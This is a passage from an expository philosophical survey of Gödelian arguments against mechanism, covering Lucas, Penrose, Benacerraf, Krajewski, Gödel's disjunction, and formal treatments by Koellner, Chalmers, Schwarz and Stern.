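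Webb gave a longer answer in his 1990 introduction to Gödel's note, which *Intuition and Ingenuity* discusses at length. He argued that Turing was analysing what it means to "effectively remember" something during a calculation, such as how many times one has carried out a subroutine. To do this, a person or a machine must change from one distinguishable state to another. States of mind may hold much richer memories, but only those that the symbols and steps of the calculation produce matter here. Webb conceded that Turing's argument would be threatened if a procedure could use the meaning of an abstract term to grasp infinitely complicated relations, but he thought the universal machine makes up for a surprisingly wide class of complicated states. *Intuition and Ingenuity* calls this too hasty, because Gödel doubted that symbols could always replace understanding.

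Kleene and Webb seem right about the thesis. Sieg argues that Gödel misread Turing, whose 1936 argument was not meant to show that mental procedures never go beyond mechanical ones. Someone who is only carrying out a mechanical procedure should not need to develop new understanding. But the misreading need not count against Gödel's own view. Cassou-Noguès concludes from unpublished notes that Gödel took Turing to have defined the procedures that depend only on the form of symbols, not their meaning. Gödel could therefore use Turing's definition to generalise his own theorem while maintaining that people have other finite procedures, which rely on meaning.

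But this defence of the thesis also limits its use in supporting mechanism. The thesis is safe from Gödel's objection because it covers only instructions that someone can fix and communicate in advance. For the same reason, it does not apply to a mind whose understanding develops in some other way. Neither the thesis nor Webb's dilemma refutes the claim that human understanding does not work by effective methods, so the mechanist needs a different argument against that claim.

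In his later work, Turing thought that an intelligent mind needs "initiative" as well as discipline, and he wanted to find out what initiative consists of in people and copy it in machines. Sieg notes that the machines Turing had in mind would interact with their environment. Such machines could also develop, so development would not distinguish people from machines. But neither Gödel's theorem nor the thesis can settle whether development can take a machine as far as it takes people.

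Gödel's position also rested on the belief, which few mechanists share, that the mind is separate from matter. In a version of the note that Wang published in 1974, Gödel said that Turing's argument becomes valid if we assume that the brain works basically like a digital computer, which he thought very likely, and that there is no mind separate from matter, which he considered a prejudice of our time. By his own account, then, his objection is of little use to an anti-mechanist who accepts both assumptions.

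### The parallel with Hilbert

Webb also found "surprisingly close contact" between formalism and mechanism. The diagonal argument suggests how the two might be parallel. According to Sieg, Hilbert transferred Kronecker's demand for finite methods from mathematics itself to the axiomatic theories in which people present it. A theory could then be about infinite sets, as long as people could check its proofs by finite means. An opponent might object that no fixed set of formal rules can capture even the calculable functions, because g will always fall outside the functions the rules define. Kleene's failed attempt provides a reply to this objection, whether the rules are meant to describe mathematics or the mind.

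Hilbert's hope for a finite proof of consistency is harder to defend, but the usual refutation needs the premise that some formal system contains every finite method. An argument like Lucas's needs the opposite kind of premise about people, that no formal system contains all of their methods. This may be part of what Webb meant when he called incompleteness arguments double-edged.

Gödel still had some doubt about the premise on finite methods when he came to accept it in 1933. Cassou-Noguès found a remark that Gödel had crossed out in a lecture draft from that year. Gödel had written that nobody could be absolutely certain that ordinary arithmetic covers all finite methods, because it was impossible to describe every procedure for constructing calculable functions.

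Turing's definition removes only part of this doubt. If the thesis is true, there is a program for every calculable function. But a finite proof may also have to show that a program always gives a value, and for any sound formal system of arithmetic, some programs always give a value although the system cannot prove that they do. Webb therefore had good reason to distrust a quick refutation of Hilbert.

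Even so, incompleteness seems to have damaged formalism more than mechanism. Hilbert had set a definite task, and if PA contains all finite methods, nobody can complete it. Gödel later proved PA consistent, but he used abstract functions that went beyond Hilbert's finite methods, and he described his approach as an extension of them. Mechanism does not require a machine to prove its own consistency. It would be in difficulty only if people could establish the consistency of any machine that matched them, since the machine could not do so itself.

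## Who knows that the machine is consistent? Other replies to Lucas and Penrose

Webb grants that for each machine, Lucas can find a truth that it misses, but denies that this makes him more than a machine. An older objection is that Lucas may not be able to recognize such a truth. Gödel's construction gives him a sentence G for any machine, but he knows that G is true only if he knows that the machine is consistent.

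The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper appeared, against a similar argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. As Lucas reports it, Putnam thought that the anti-mechanist slides from the true statement

I can see that (if the machine is consistent, then G)

to the false one

if the machine is consistent, then I can see that G.

A machine can prove the conditional inside the first statement, so only the second would distinguish a mind from the machine. According to Krajewski, Nagel and Newman answered that Putnam "dogmatically" assumed that the machine could match any proof of its consistency that a person might find. Perhaps he did, but refuting mechanism requires a reason to think that people can find proofs that the machine can't.

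Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives an example of how hard it can be to know that a system is consistent. The example adds the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to PA as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that every whole number has a certain mechanically checkable property. If the hypothesis is false, some number lacks the property, PA can verify this by calculation, and the enlarged system is inconsistent. If it is true, all the enlarged system's axioms are true, so the system is consistent. Knowing whether this system's Gödel sentence is true therefore requires settling the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had done when Koellner wrote. Lucas could have written the Gödel sentence down, but Gödel's reasoning would not have told him whether it was true.

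Lucas's first answer was that any machine equivalent to a mind must be consistent because minds are. People contradict themselves, but they correct the mistake when they notice it, and he compares such lapses to a machine's occasional malfunctions. Krajewski replies that a contradiction can stay hidden for a long time. Gottlob Frege's logical system turned out to be inconsistent, and a mind or a large program might likewise work well in ordinary use and still contain a contradiction. Lucas admits that his argument "can avail us nothing" against someone who believes that all minds are inconsistent machines, though he thinks such a person has given up on rational argument. He also points out that one can know something without being infallible about it. This is a good defence of the claim that we know ordinary arithmetic to be consistent, but it helps less with a machine that matches everything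 a person could ever prove, because that machine may look nothing like ordinary arithmetic.

### Which machine?

Benacerraf accepts for the sake of argument that we prove only truths, and still finds a gap. He reconstructs Lucas's reasoning as follows. Let S* be everything that follows logically from what I can prove, and suppose that there is a machine W with three properties:

1. I can prove that W includes basic arithmetic.
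2. I can prove that everything W proves belongs to S*.
3. W proves everything in S*.

Since I prove only truths, S* is consistent, and by giving this argument I have proved that it is. By (2), I can then prove that W is consistent, and by (1) I can express this in arithmetic as Con(W). By (3), W also proves Con(W), so by the second incompleteness theorem W is inconsistent. But by (2) everything that W proves is in S*, so S* is inconsistent too, which is a contradiction.

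Benacerraf points out that the contradiction shows only that no machine has all three properties, not that (3) is false of every machine, as Lucas would conclude. There may be a machine that proves everything I can, as long as I cannot prove (1) or (2) about it. In his words, "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one." This would hold even if someone gave me a readable copy of my own program.

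Lucas objects that mechanism has no content if the mechanist refuses to specify a machine. He can reasonably require a specific machine in his contest with the mechanist, but a claim can be true even if nobody can give an instance of it. For example, someone in a crowd may hold the winning ticket although no one there knows who it is.

Benacerraf's result concerns proof, but we can also learn things in other ways. Feferman quotes a footnote in which Gödel allowed that brain physiology might one day establish "with empirical certainty" that the brain is a Turing machine, and identify the part that does mathematics. Chalmers (1995) adds in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that a machine could learn of its own consistency from outside evidence without contradicting Gödel's theorem, which limits only what the machine can prove from its own resources.

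### The mechanist's word

Lucas thinks the "dialectical" character of his argument answers Putnam. In his game the mechanist has to propose a machine first, and Lucas can then ask whether it is consistent. He compares this to a two-stage examination in which the mechanist must certify that the machine is consistent before it can sit the final paper. The claim that it is consistent therefore rests "on the word of the mechanist" and not on the mind's mathematical ability.

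If the mechanist hesitates, Lucas asks whether the machine would assert its own Gödel sentence. If it would, then by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent and a poor model of a mind. If it would not, it is consistent, because an inconsistent machine asserts every sentence. Lucas can then assert the Gödel sentence himself.

Wang objected that no mechanical procedure decides which machines are consistent. Lucas replied that we can still sometimes tell, and cited Gerhard Gentzen's proof that arithmetic is consistent. Krajewski uses a stronger fact, that no program can even list exactly the consistent machines. If one did, a second program could print all their Gödel sentences and everything that follows from these and PA. All of this would be true, so the second program would be a consistent machine and would appear on the list. It would therefore print its own Gödel sentence, which Gödel's theorem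 rules out.

Krajewski concludes that Lucas's demand is circular, since only a mechanist with non-mechanical powers could always meet it. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because Lucas asks for a guarantee only about the machine the mechanist proposes, and a mechanist who is a machine could give correct guarantees for many machines. But then Lucas refutes only the machines that come with a guarantee, and the machine that matches us may be one that nobody can guarantee.

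Lucas's defence has a simpler weakness. Once the mechanist has said that the machine is consistent, a second machine can combine this with the conditional "if it is consistent, then G" and assert G as well. Lucas is relying on what the mechanist told him, so his asserting G does not show that he has an ability machines lack.

### If Lucas answers by rule

Suppose instead that Lucas asks for no guarantee and answers machines by a fixed rule. Number all the machines, and suppose that the rule meets three conditions:

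1. A program can compute the answer from the machine's number, though for some numbers it may give no answer.
2. The rule gives an answer to every consistent machine.
3. The answer to a consistent machine is an arithmetical sentence that the machine does not assert.

Krajewski proves that the answers, taken together, are inconsistent. Let A be the set of all answers. Since a program can compute them, some machine, number k, asserts exactly the sentences in A. If A were consistent, machine k would be consistent, so by (2) the rule would give it an answer. By (3), machine k would not assert this answer, so the answer would not be in A. But A contains every answer, so A is inconsistent.

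The answers do not have to be true, and the rule does not have to use Gödel's theorem, so a cleverer construction would not help Lucas. If he does use Gödel sentences, mistaking a single inconsistent machine for a consistent one is enough to make him contradict himself. An inconsistent machine proves its own Gödel sentence, and PA can check that proof, so PA proves that the sentence is false. Anyone who accepts PA and gives that sentence as his answer has therefore contradicted himself.

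Krajewski credits Wang and Webb with parts of the idea, and the philosopher G. Lee Bowie with first using it, in 1982, to show that Lucas was inconsistent. Webb argued that if Lucas has an effective way to stump every machine, then some machine has it too. Krajewski's theorem goes further, implying that no person or machine can have such a method and give consistent answers. Webb's machine can still construct a Gödel sentence for every machine it is given, but it cannot assert them all and remain consistent.

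The charge of inconsistency applies only to someone who commits himself to every answer in advance. Lucas could instead decide case by case, and answer only when he is satisfied that the machine is consistent. If he follows a rule in deciding, he will fail to answer some consistent machines. But if he claims to recognise every consistent machine without a rule, he is assuming the power he set out to prove he has.

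### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even in pure mathematics, or there are "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems", or both. A diophantine problem asks whether an equation has solutions in whole numbers, and it is absolutely unsolvable if no humanly conceivable proof can settle it.

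Suppose that the statements people can prove, given unlimited time and paper, are exactly those that some machine F produces. If people prove only truths, F is sound and therefore consistent. Then Con(F), the statement that F is consistent, is true but F does not produce it, so people cannot prove it. They cannot prove its negation either, because that is false. Con(F) is equivalent to a diophantine problem, which is therefore absolutely unsolvable.

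Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". Feferman notes that it depends on the assumption that the mind is consistent, since an inconsistent mind could prove everything. It also depends on a heavily idealised notion of what people can prove. The disjunction follows from those assumptions, and a mechanist who accepts them must accept that there are arithmetical truths people can never prove. This is an objection to mechanism only for someone who believes, as Gödel did but could not show, that people can in principle solve every mathematical problem.

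He thought that both alternatives counted against materialism. The first would mean that the mind does more than the brain, and the second that mathematics is not our creation, because a creator knows all the properties of what he creates. The second inference seems weak, since people invented chess and can still fail to work out who wins with perfect play.

Koellner restates the argument in a formal system called EAT. It contains PA, a notion of truth for sentences that do not themselves mention truth, and an operator K, where "K(P)" means that an idealised human mind can prove P. The rules for K are generous to the anti-mechanist. The mind can prove all logical truths and whatever follows from things it can prove, it proves only truths, and if it can prove something, it can prove that it can. EAT proves Gödel's disjunction. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson found how three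 versions of mechanism fare in it:

- *Some machine matches the mind.* Reinhardt proved that this is consistent with EAT.
- *The mind can prove that some machine matches it.* Carlson proved that this is consistent with EAT too.
- *There is a particular machine that the mind can prove to be its match.* Reinhardt proved that this contradicts EAT.

These results make Benacerraf's conclusion precise. A mind may be a machine, and may even be able to prove that it is one, but it cannot prove which machine it is. The results also show that no argument from the principles of EAT can refute mechanism. An anti-mechanist would need further principles, and Koellner finds none in Lucas or in Penrose's first book.

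Gödel expected that such principles would turn up. He told Wang that solving what he called the intensional paradoxes would make it possible to prove that minds are not machines. These paradoxes arise when people apply notions such as knowledge and provability to sentences that mention those same notions.

### Penrose's first argument

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the Gödelian argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He also argued, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that consciousness must arise from quantum processes. He prefers to start from Turing's work on programs that never halt. The core of the argument, in its 1994 wording, runs as follows:

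1. Let A be a procedure containing every method that mathematicians have for establishing that a calculation never ends. When we give it the numbers q and n, it halts only if program q never halts on input n.
2. Applying A to the pair (n, n) is itself a calculation on the single number n, so some program k carries it out.
3. Program k on input k is therefore the same calculation as A on the pair (k, k). If it halted, then by (1) program k would never halt on input k. So it never halts.
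4. We now know that program k never halts on input k, but A cannot establish this.

Webb's reply addresses the second and third steps, because a machine can find k from the instructions for A. Putnam's addresses the fourth, because we can know that the calculation never halts only if we know that A makes no mistakes. By 1994 Penrose had accepted Putnam's point. He now concluded that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm", which is close to Gödel's view and is generally accepted by Penrose's critics. He then tried to show that mathematicians could not be using an unknowable one either.

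Penrose wrote in 1989 that an algorithm too obscure for us to check "flies in the face of what mathematics is all about", since mathematicians build their subject out of simple and obvious steps. In 1994 he argued that if we saw the axioms and rules of the system behind our reasoning, we would recognise the axioms as true and the rules as valid. Chalmers answers that the system need not consist of readable axioms and rules. It might be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Craig's method turns such a machine into a formal system, but the axioms are just the machine's outputs in repeated form. To see that these axioms are true, we would already have to know that the machine outputs only truths.

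Putnam similarly objected in his review that people might have a program in full and still be unable to tell what it does. Krajewski imagines a robot called Luke, the product of many generations of evolution on the moon, whose mathematical ability exactly equals Lucas's. Human scientists could have Luke's program and never discover that the two were equal. Penrose finds the emergence of such a program too miraculous to take seriously. He may be right that it is unlikely, but that is a judgement about evolution and brains, and Gödel's theorem does not support it.

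In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, Feferman (1995) lists a series of logical mistakes in the 1994 book. For example, Penrose states that a consistent system stays consistent when one adds its Gödel sentence as an axiom. PA together with the statement that PA is inconsistent is a counterexample. Feferman does not think that correcting the mistakes would change the case. He finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but because mathematicians reach proofs by insight and heuristic reasoning, not by anything like a search through all possible proofs. He says the Gödelian argument does not strengthen this conviction.

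### Penrose's new argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, near the end of its third chapter, which does not require us to inspect the system and see that it is sound. Chalmers, who thinks most readers missed it, reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound. So, on this supposition, F is sound, and so is the larger system F′, which consists of F and the extra axiom "I am F".
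3. Therefore the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But I have just derived that sentence, using only my own powers and the supposition that I am F, which is all that F′ contains.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. Since F could be any formal system, I am not a machine.

Chalmers first notes that the argument shows only that I cannot know that I am F. That would still be striking, since it would seem to prevent me from discovering even empirically which machine I am. Penrose replied that the argument requires me only to suppose that I am F, not to know it.

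Webb's book came out fourteen years earlier, but one of his points applies here. A robot could go through the same six steps and conclude that no machine can model it, which would be false. So either some step is wrong or the robot is not entitled to a premise that people are entitled to. Webb's reasoning does not show which, so one has to examine what the six-step argument assumes about knowledge and truth.

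Chalmers locates the error in the premise that I know I am sound, because he can derive a contradiction from it without mentioning machines. Diagonalisation gives a sentence D that is equivalent to "I do not believe D". If I believed D, I would also believe that I do not believe D. But I would believe that I do believe D, because I am aware of my own beliefs, so my beliefs would be inconsistent. Hence, if my beliefs are consistent, I do not believe D, and D is true. Suppose I am certain that my beliefs are consistent. Then I can conclude that D is true, so I believe D, and my beliefs are inconsistent.

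Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025), uses a related paradox against Lucas's original argument. Let D now be equivalent to "I do not know D". If I knew D, it would be true, and so I would not know it. Therefore I do not know D, which is what D states. But I have proved D from premises I know, so it seems that I know it. Schwarz assumes only that whatever I know is true and that I can come to know something by proving it from what I know, so he needs no premise about my consistency. Lucas relies on the second assumption when he follows Gödel's proof. Schwarz also offered a version about belief, but in 2026 he agreed with a reader that it had a gap.

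Putnam thought that Lucas did not know that the machine is consistent. Schwarz instead suspects that our concept of mathematical knowledge is subtly inconsistent, so that no serious philosophical argument can rest on it. If he is right, a proof of mechanism that relied on this concept would be no more reliable than Lucas's refutation of mechanism.

It may be possible to keep the concept but restrict it. In EAT, the mind can prove without contradiction that whatever it can prove is true, because K is an operator and does not apply to the code numbers of sentences, so D cannot be constructed. This fits Benacerraf's remark that I can go on "proving" my own consistency so long as I do not do it in arithmetical form. Chalmers's contradiction therefore depends on how the mind expresses its knowledge that it is sound, and does not show that a mind can never have that knowledge.

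The restriction also blocks Penrose's argument. When he calls F′ sound, he applies "true" to a system that contains a sentence about what he can prove. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* (2003), Shapiro argues that Penrose seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, in which case his premises are inconsistent. The usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or require assumptions that a mechanist need not grant. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner tries a system called DTK, in which truth can apply to sentences about truth. Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK, which can neither prove nor refute either half of Gödel's disjunction.

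The outcome depends on the theory of truth. Stern's *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?* (2018) uses a different theory, KF, and derives the conclusion Gödel hoped for, that the mind is not a machine. The argument uses the Liar sentence, which states that it is not true. If a machine working in classical logic matched the mind, it would prove "the Liar or not the Liar". Since the mind proves only truths, this disjunction would be true. In KF, one of its two halves would then have to be true, but each half leads to a contradiction.

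Gödel sentences and consistency play no direct part in this argument, so Putnam's objection does not apply. The difficulty is that KF proves some sentences that it also proves not to be true. Stern accepts that KF can establish that the mind is not a machine, but not that it is true that the mind is not a machine. His paper *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* examines another theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but he judges the result implausible because it relies on a "pathological feature".
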